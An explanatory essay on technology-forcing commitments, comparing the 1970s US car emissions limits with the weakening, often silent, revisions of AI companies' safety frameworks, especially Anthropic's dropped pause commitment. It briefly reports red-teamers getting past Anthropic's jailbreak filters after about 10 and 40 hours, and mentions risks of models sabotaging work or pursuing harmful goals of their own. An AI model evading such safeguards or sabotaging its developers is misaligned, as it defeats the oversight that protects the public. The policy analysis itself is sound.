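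### Car emissions and the catalytic converter

Carmakers made much more progress after their deadlines slipped. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 called for 90% cuts in carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from new cars by 1975. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes that nobody knew at the time how manufacturers would do it. Setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet is known as technology forcing. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill could "prevent continued production of automobiles", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*.

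The Act let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year if manufacturers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency studied the available technology and held a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to grant a suspension. The EPA granted one in 1973, and further delays followed. Manufacturers still introduced catalytic converters for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in 1975, and converters that also controlled nitrogen oxides in 1981.

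One likely reason is that the EPA set interim limits for 1975 cars that were looser than the Act's but stricter than those for 1974. The strictest applied to cars sold in California. Manufacturers still had to reduce emissions, even though they had more time to reach the final target.

An interim duty can preserve some preparation even if everyone expects a waiver. In the earlier AI example, staff who were certain of a waiver would not spend 40 on safeguards to avoid a loss of 10. If the waiver required them to complete 30 worth of those safeguards before release, they would still have to do most of the work.

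The way the EPA granted extensions probably helped too. Mulloy could lift his own constraint, but a carmaker had to persuade an agency that independently assessed the technology. Each suspension under the escape clause lasted only a year, so a manufacturer that did nothing would soon have to make its case again.

Other rules also put pressure on manufacturers. California could set stricter standards than the rest of the country, and Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) describes the state's early use of that power as a major reason that converters became standard. From 1974, EPA rules required new cars with converters to use unleaded petrol, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*. Lead ruins converters, so they would have been of little use without unleaded petrol.

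The carmakers also found it harder to resist the limits together. In 1969 the government had accused them of colluding to keep cleaner technology off the market. The settlement barred them from sharing unpublished policies on pollution controls or making joint statements to the agencies that set emission standards, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Air Quality* explains. A carmaker that planned to ask for more time therefore had to worry that a rival would show the limits were achievable. AI companies that coordinate on safety could remove that worry if they also agree on which requirements they will tell regulators are impossible.

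General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, but Chrysler seems not to have, possibly because it doubted that regulators would enforce the Act. *Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008) attributes this suggestion to *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005). Chrysler had some grounds for doubt, since Congress had left the EPA with few options for enforcing the law. The comparison fits the theory, because companies facing the same rule made different efforts and may have had different expectations about enforcement. But Chrysler was also the smallest of the three and had less to spend on research.

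A demanding law was not enough by itself. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compared the emission limits with a 1969 federal airbag mandate for the same industry. The results were quite different, and airbags did not become standard in new American cars until the 1990s. They argue that how regulators implement such policies strongly affects whether new technology develops and spreads.

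AI companies could copy some of the EPA's process. A waiver could expire after a few months and require the company to limit access to the model in the meantime, while an outside body checked whether the missing safeguards were really infeasible. But interim requirements may work less well for AI than for cars, because a company that has completed half of its security work may still be unable to stop a thief from copying its model, whereas halving a car's emissions makes the air cleaner.

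## How the companies' commitments have been rewritten

American carmakers had to make their case to the EPA to get more time, but an AI company can relax its own safety framework by publishing a new version. Readers then have to work out what has changed. Zhu (2026) did this for seven companies in *Silent Revision* and found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them, often without the companies making that clear.

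### What happened to 710 commitments

Zhu gathered the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and any explanations the companies had written for their revisions. Seven of the companies had issued more than one version. Zhu compared 710 commitments individually across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

A commitment here is any statement that the company must, will, intends to or may do something. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses or what consequence follows. Rewording alone does not count. For example, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and later changed this to "at least every twelve months", which Zhu counted as a weakening.

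Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding, such as a companion document. The 75% excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the share of weakenings to 48%, but that is probably too generous to the companies, because a new statement about what a company "may" do also counts as an addition.

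Lasting changes to the loan covenants in Luneva's sample more often went the other way. Safety policy clauses are not closely comparable with debt limits, but one would expect this contrast, since only the loan covenants need a second party's consent to change.

### How much the companies pointed out

Zhu also classified each change by how fully the company disclosed it. A change was "announced" if someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the company named the commitment or the general topic but didn't give the direction or substance of the change, and "silent" if the company didn't mention it.

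Let *M* be the number of material changes, including additions, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number partially announced. Zhu calculated two rates:

strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*)/*M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S*/*M*

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so these rates cover the other eight pairs. They contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate is therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

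Google DeepMind's change to one of its thresholds shows why the middle category matters. The threshold had described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers would know the definitions had changed but would be unlikely to guess that one had become vaguer.

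On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, which counts only changes that companies left out altogether, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the difference on the strict measure comes from partial announcements, which mention a topic without revealing the direction of the change. These made up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe what is new.

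Whatever the reason, this reduces what a company loses by overriding a commitment. In the earlier example, staff were quicker to give up preparing when nobody criticized the company for a reset.

A long explanation can still omit material changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, yet by the strict measure it did not disclose 67% of the material changes. It has published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change.

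In March 2025 Meta edited its framework without giving it a new version number. It deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework now applied only to models that exceeded the capabilities of existing ones, not to those that equalled them. Meta also reworded the condition for withholding a model. Zhu judged both edits material but left them out of the rates above.

### How far to trust these figures

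Zhu wrote the coding rules, decided the disputed cases and had no second human coder. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding and carried out the later checks. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Agreement on that last question was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

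The lenient rate is the least reliable result, because it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings hardly changed. That share depends partly on a rule that counts any change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, but it is still 70% without those cases.

Three revisions, two by Anthropic and one by Meta, account for 63% of the changes used to calculate the silence rates. Those rates exclude the revisions for which Anthropic published a redline. The count also weights every change equally, so dropping an item from a list counts as much as dropping a promise to pause. Seeing what the companies gave up requires reading the clauses.

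### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic lists most of its changes on its website. Together with Zhu's comparison and the documents themselves, they give this history:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commits the company to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces the general pause with interim measures; widens the exception for rivals; allows six months between tests instead of three |
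| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the set of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that the company remains free to pause |
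| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives an oversight body more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold |

Anthropic began weakening its commitment to pause long before version 3.0. Version 2.0 dropped the requirement to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. If Anthropic could not put the next level of safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

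Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy kept a narrower commitment to pause. Once one model needed the stronger ASL-3 security, Anthropic would not train other models that were at least as capable until that security was in place, and it would pause training if necessary. The policy also provided for deleting a model's weights.

Meanwhile, Anthropic broadened its escape clause. Williams and Freund describe the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said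 it would then also invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

The second condition is far easier to meet. Because several companies were building similar models, Anthropic's staff could reasonably have expected it to apply at some point. In the earlier example, a clause that staff expect to use half the time removes most of the incentive to prepare. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote. The opening of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

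### Version 3.0

Anthropic removed that sentence in February 2026, arguing that a unilateral pause could leave less careful developers in the lead. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay in one situation, described in an appendix. Anthropic must have developed a "highly capable" model, or be about to, and have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but it may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

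Under version 2, the safeguards applied unless a rival's conduct gave Anthropic a reason to relax them, whereas version 3's commitment to delay applies only if Anthropic can show that no rival is close. The commitment therefore does not apply in a tight race, when the pressure to release unfinished work is greatest. But a company with a clear lead loses less by waiting, so this promise may be more credible than the old one. If it is, it could deter more in the few cases it covers.

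Version 3.0 also merged two AI research thresholds, keeping only the higher one. That threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, defined as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year. The lower threshold had been a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If Anthropic had reached it, the company would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

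On 10 February 2026, two weeks before this change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company thus deleted a threshold that its models were approaching. But it had already promised to report on the related risk of sabotage by each clearly more capable model, and version 3.0 added sabotage as a risk category.

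Anthropic also moved its hardest security standard into the recommendations for industry. This standard, Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, is meant to stop even states from stealing a model's weights. The company committed to maintaining the ASL-3 protections it already had. Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite lowered the safeguards promised for future models but left existing safeguards unchanged. They also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

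Other deletions were less visible. Zhu found that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, without mentioning the change. Version 2.2 had also required a new round of testing when a model became notably more capable, which Anthropic measured as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic did not announce that it had removed this trigger, though it did announce that it would publish risk reports every three to six months.

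Zhu counted 56 weakenings, 4 strengthenings and 26 additions in this rewrite. Some of the additions matter for deterrence. For example, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway. Requiring both approvals should make it harder to go ahead on that argument.

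The public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is an attempt to keep the forcing function without the pause. Anthropic says it will openly grade itself on these goals but that they are not hard commitments. It will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it. Such promises about resets are rare in these documents, but Anthropic alone judges why it has changed a goal. In April 2026 the company reported that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both are small compared with the safeguards whose absence would once have required a pause.

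### Later changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic described version 3.1 as two clarifications, neither of which significantly changed the policy, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced 61 commitments through this revision and found 56 unchanged, four weaker and one new. The redline showed all five changes, but Anthropic's two written summaries left out one, about which internal models a risk report must cover. Anthropic mentioned another in the summaries, about how it uses staff feedback on its reports, but did not say whether the change made the commitment stronger or weaker.

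Version 3.2 strengthened outside checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers.

In version 3.4, the most recent in Zhu's collection, Anthropic reaches the AI research threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. The normal rate was previously that of 2018–2024, but progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. The first condition adds a way to reach the threshold, while the tougher comparison could make the second condition harder to meet. A change like this is hard to label as a weakening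 or a correction, even with both texts to hand.

Anthropic can still change its policy quickly. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without the delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has issued only two versions of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Beta version in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Zhu compared them and found 30 changes that weakened the framework, 2 that strengthened it and 10 that added to it. OpenAI explained the revision in a list of twelve items, but 57% of the changes were unannounced by the strict measure and 24% by the lenient one.

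The company did announce its escape clause, as item eleven. The clause depends on a rival's release, which is public, so it is easier to check than the footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which depends on a rival being about to pass a threshold. Outsiders may have no way to know that. They would still find it hard to judge whether two sets of safeguards were comparable.

OpenAI made some other changes that it did not mention. In the Beta version, it said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to deepen the testing of its models. Version 2 has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. A new footnote says that models made by adapting or compressing a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That may be sensible for a smaller copy of a harmless model, but it also gives OpenAI a reason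 not to test a fine-tuned version that has gained a dangerous skill.

The Beta version also provided for a team to look for new kinds of risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers gave OpenAI's second version almost no credit on this point, and no other company scored above 10%.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Zhu's collection, assembled for a paper published the following month, contains no replacement for version 2, though it does include a corrected copy from June 2025 and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026. Until the new text appears, neither outsiders nor the staff now preparing for the old requirements can tell whether OpenAI will tighten or loosen its commitments.

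### How firm the promises to halt were

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion asks whether the company has a clear policy of halting development if it cannot make its safeguards good enough. No company scored above 50%, which stands for a partial commitment with important gaps. Four reached it:

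| Company | What it promised | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | To pause training of more capable models | Softer language about models already in use |
| OpenAI (version 2) | To halt development at the Critical level | Nothing on withdrawing a released model |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system | Leaves the decision to the company |

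The other eight scored 25% or less. So a company can be free to continue development even if its framework is one of the eight in which Anterola and colleagues found conditions for halting it.

Even these scores are partly out of date. Anthropic's 50% includes credit for a pause commitment that the company has since dropped. In April 2026 Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its list of changes.

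Several companies also judge a model's risk against that of their competitors' models. Under Meta's wording, a dangerous model would not meet the trigger if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. In 2025 Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already create. Under such clauses, if one company releases a dangerous model, the others may be able to release theirs without a waiver or a reset.

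### Corrections and retreats

Companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone had tried to run one, so some rules were bound to be wrong. After its framework's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. Hurried tests that miss a dangerous capability offer little protection, but the longer interval is weaker on paper, and Anthropic adopted it after missing its original deadline.

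Williams and Freund defend version 3.0 on similar grounds. If Anthropic could not meet its requirements, it could keep the pause commitment and fall behind its rivals, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Invoking the clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was untrue. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the commitment because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not follow. They had already thought a pause unlikely. If Anthropic's staff thought so too, dropping the promise lost less deterrence, although the fear of embarrassment could still have kept them working to meet the requirements.

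If the early mistakes were random, some rules would have been too lax and others too strict, and companies would have strengthened rules about as often as they weakened them. A 75% share of weakenings doesn't fit that pattern well. But the changes could still be corrections if the early rules were mostly too strict. People find it easy to write strict rules for a distant danger, and they discover the drawbacks only when the rules start to bind.

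The timing of a change is a better clue, though not a decisive one. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The final framework, published in August, omitted the draft's thresholds. It looks as if xAI removed a limit because Grok 4 had crossed it. But companies also tend to discover that a threshold is badly designed when a model gets close to it, so an honest correction could come then too. An outside body could help tell the two apart by examining the reasons for a change before it took effect, but none of these companies needed outside approval.

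The texts also cannot show how a company behaves, since companies at very different stages of preparing their safeguards could publish the same framework. A developer may take more precautions than it promises, or fewer. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its tests, but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in place when it dropped its pause commitment. Dropping the commitment changed the consequence the company would face if it were unprepared for a later threshold, but no version of the policy shows how that affected its staff's work.

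## What insiders and critics say the commitments did

The fullest insider account of how Anthropic's policy affected work at the company is Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. He knows the subject well but is not neutral, since he helped develop the original idea and later led the rewrite. One commenter pointed out that he also stands to gain a fortune through his marriage if Anthropic goes public.

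His critics also have a position to defend, since several had long predicted that the policy would give way. The most credible statements from either side are therefore admissions that didn't serve the speaker's interests.

### Filters that many teams had to build

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear success, which was making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving help they are supposed to refuse. The policy required this resistance at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's safety levels. He believes the company would not have made its models as resistant without something very like the policy.

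Researchers worked on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks. Engineers then had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and checked that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, but the policy gave them a shared goal, and the officer in charge of the policy met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work.

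Karnofsky is unsure whether the effort was worthwhile and concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time. This admission makes him more believable on the narrower claim that the policy changed what they did.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, questioned how much protection the filters give, estimating that someone could get past any model's defences with roughly 10 hours of effort. His main example turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's filters did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that test replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours, and that the flaw had since been fixed. The policy may therefore have led to a lot of effort but only moderate protection.

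Habryka also weakened his own argument that the push for conditional commitments wasted much of the AI safety field's talent. He first claimed that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around the policy, but lowered his estimate to 15% or 20% after Karnofsky disputed it. The new figure is an outsider's guess, but it shows that even a harsh critic thinks the policy influenced a substantial amount of work.

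### A security standard that seemed out of reach

Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security team faster and to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but may have taken effort away from duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

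Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the limits on data.

The next level, ASL-4, was much harder to meet. Staff generally understood it to require protection against theft by states, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. "The urgency and focus of the path to ASL-3 was no longer present," he writes. Staff could pursue long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply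 soon.

The earlier formula for preparing leaves this problem out because it assumes that staff who try to build the safeguards will succeed. If they succeed in time with probability *q*, and otherwise face the same consequence as if they had done nothing, preparing pays only if

*c* < *q*[(1 − *w*)*P* + *wk*]

In the worked example, preparing safeguards lowers the staff's payoff by 40, and an enforced pause lowers it by 100. If staff have a one-in-five chance of finishing in time, preparing reduces their expected loss from a pause by only 20, so they do not prepare even if they are certain that the leaders will enforce it. A threat can therefore fail even when people believe it, if they see little chance of avoiding the penalty.

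It is hard to check whether ASL-4 was out of reach. Karnofsky and Anthropic both cite a RAND report that calls the highest level on its security scale, SL5, "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level lower, so the RAND report does not settle the question. Habryka offers better support for the claim. He says he told Anthropic employees long before the rewrite that they could not make their systems safe from state hackers, and that nearly all of them dismissed this.

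### Anthropic's review of its own policy

In its own assessment, published the same day as Karnofsky's post, Anthropic also credits the policy with the filters and adds that the company met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. Their agreement is weak confirmation because both accounts come from people responsible for the change.

Anthropic also claims some influence on others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

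Anthropic believes the main failure was that its thresholds did not persuade the world that AI had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

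Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, which would have been a much less visible reset than the one it chose. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The announcement does not mention two of Karnofsky's complaints, that security work may have gone to the wrong places and that staff felt pressure to judge models safe. He had less reason than the company to protect its image, but more reason to show that the old policy needed replacing.

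### Whether pausing alone would help

The first argument for dropping the commitment is competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from Version 3.0 arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Karnofsky adds that some rivals would see a pause as an opportunity. He also thinks raising the alarm on ambiguous evidence would make Anthropic look deluded.

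A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that this reasoning assesses the promise only once the race is under way. Nuclear retaliation does no good after a first strike, but the expectation of it may prevent the strike. Likewise, a pause may be pointless in the middle of a race, but a credible promise to pause might have kept the race from becoming so intense. This is Kydland and Prescott's argument applied to rivals. It holds only if rivals would have responded to such a promise, and Karnofsky believes that at least some would not.

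Other critics think Anthropic could do more to change the political climate it complains about. Williams and Freund argue that if competition makes a lone pause futile, as Anthropic reasons, the company should be pushing harder for strong regulation than it is.

Anthropic's position had shifted somewhat by November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he wanted companies to slow down and said Anthropic had taken some first steps by itself. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

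Halting general release is a smaller sacrifice than halting training, so this does not contradict what Anthropic said in February. But it suggests that the company sees some value in holding back even when its rivals are not forced to do the same. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, apparently an Anthropic employee, had predicted that any pause would happen because the company thought it wise, not because of a policy alone. If so, Anthropic could have held back without the old promise, though the promise may have led it to prepare earlier.

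### Pressure to judge a model safe

A second argument for the change is that a promise people do not expect to keep distorts their judgement. Karnofsky says he felt pressure to judge models safe because the next threshold would have required a pause or slowdown, which he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He expects the new risk reports to be more honest because their conclusions do not trigger such a severe consequence.

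Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If everyone at Anthropic had shared that belief, declaring a threshold should not have frightened them so much. They were probably frightened because the company would have had to either pause development or publicly abandon its policy, and both would have hurt. The pressure he felt is therefore evidence that overriding the old commitment still carried a penalty.

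A commenter called aysja drew a different lesson, arguing that if a company feels such pressure, we should doubt its ability to govern itself, and that removing the pause leaves it free to release a dangerous model. Commercial pressure will also grow as models become more powerful. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and that executives had not imposed it. But such reluctance can bias a safety assessment even if no executive encourages it.

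An independent assessor could reduce the bias without removing the consequence. Karnofsky supports outside review but describes practical obstacles. Reviewers would see highly sensitive information, and many of the obvious candidates have ties to Anthropic's staff, who could also become major donors to the candidates' organisations. Anthropic was piloting outside review in February, but its policy required such review only in limited circumstances.

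In Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, the director of METR, warns that giving up fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. NASA's engineers similarly came to accept worsening O-ring damage.

Habryka's experience gives some support to the argument about distorted judgement. He says people often told him that America had to build powerful AI before China did. When he replied that China could steal the models, they pointed to Anthropic's commitment to prevent that. If the commitment was never realistic, it misled people about the risk of theft long before Anthropic withdrew it.

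### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky rejects the objection that Anthropic could rewrite its promise at any time, because in practice rewriting it was slow and difficult. He began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. That delay was a real burden, although some of the time must have gone into designing the replacement.

The charge that Anthropic broke a promise rests mainly on what its employees told people. Habryka cites an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. In 2026 he said that he had only been describing the policy's conditions and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them.

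Habryka compared this to a website that tells a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The website has followed its own rules, but the user has good reason to feel deceived.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collects statements from both sides. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, thinks the Hubinger exchange is a poor example, but even he says that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look much firmer than they turned out to be. He calls this "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism. He also accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

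Karnofsky says he has seen few details of who promised what, or of who made important decisions because of those promises. He did not work at Anthropic when it wrote its first policy, so the fact that he has not heard such promises himself is weak evidence about those years. Thomas's admission is stronger evidence because it goes against his own side. Anthropic seems to have followed its formal rules while letting people rely on a stronger promise than those rules contained.

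Even so, a promise can affect behaviour before anyone rewrites it. If employees believed what they told Habryka, they expected a pause and had a reason to prepare for one.

### Trust in the next commitment

The third argument for the change is that revising a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly. Mowshowitz agrees, and thanks Anthropic for announcing the change instead of waiting until the day it wanted to release a model. Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both still want the company to face consequences for having made the promise.

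Mowshowitz says that, as a result, people should read the new policy as a list of intentions. He sees a pattern, because many people believed Anthropic had earlier promised not to push AI capabilities forward. Ruben Bloom recalls that employees gave him this assurance in 2022 and later pointed to the safety policy instead. Thomas and others dispute how firm the earlier assurance was. But anyone who counts it as a promise has now seen two promises fail, and in the earlier worked example, staff stopped preparing after the second waiver.

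Mowshowitz trusts a stand a company takes now more than one it promises to take later. He gives Anthropic credit for standing up to the US Department of War earlier in 2026. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that significantly hurt the company. The release pause in November could meet that test if it lasts.

Loss of trust matters for deterrence because Karnofsky relies on embarrassment to replace the threat of a pause. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew its goals were public and backed by leadership. Under the new system, people who miss a goal can expect embarrassment, annoyed bosses and worse performance reviews. He admits this is a weaker incentive than a possible halt to training, but expects more realistic goals to make up some of the difference. In his analogy, a runner goes faster when trying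 to beat a personal record than the world record.

Embarrassment depends on other people's expectations, and Anthropic has lowered them. Habryka points out that if the company misses one of its new goals, it can reply that it never called the goal a commitment. Karnofsky wants people to stop assuming that any loosening is bad and to judge each change on its merits, which would discourage bad changes without blocking good ones. Mowshowitz objects that angry reactions to loosening enforced the old promises. Critics also can't judge changes unless they notice and understand them, and Zhu found that companies often fail to point them out.

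Publishing the reasons for a decision may create some of the same pressure as a promise. Anthropic wrote a public report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. Karnofsky says that when staff later discussed changing the filters or granting an exemption, someone would often remark that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk.

### What Anthropic gave up and what rivals might copy

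Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, but came to prefer that Anthropic drop the promise openly rather than pause or use the escape clause. They acknowledge that Anthropic gave something up, because the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation. A risk report that admits a danger and then defends the release would not cause the same alarm.

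One of their suggestions is that Anthropic promise a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. This would require spending on preparation directly, instead of relying on the fear of a later delay to prompt it. Outsiders could also check it more easily than a judgement about a model's capabilities, if Anthropic published the figures.

Their largest worry about other companies is that those companies will copy the weaker promises without the risk reports and public goals. Two months after Anthropic's change, Meta loosened its rule on releasing high-risk models. The timing fits that worry but cannot show that Meta was copying Anthropic. OpenAI had also loosened its commitments before Anthropic did, adding its escape clause tied to rivals' actions in April 2025.

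Companies could copy improvements as well. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are clearly more effective and cost about the same. Amodei says that in autumn 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and that a White House accord then called for similar steps across the industry. He does not claim that the commitment led to the accord, and the accord's call for such steps does not show that other companies took them.

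### How much the testimony can establish

Judging by the testimony, the threat of a pause seems to have made Anthropic prepare when it could realistically meet the standard, and to have had much less effect when it could not. Most of the people who say this have an interest in the company's reputation or in the new policy, although Habryka's estimate gives their account some independent support.

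The difference in urgency between ASL-3 and ASL-4 might also reflect an expected reset. Thomas says staff could follow early discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025. From then on, anyone working towards ASL-4 had reason to think the requirement might disappear. Karnofsky blames the lack of urgency on an unreachable standard, but staff who expected a rewrite would have behaved much the same. Records of how much time and money went into ASL-4 work before and after January 2025 would help separate the two explanations.

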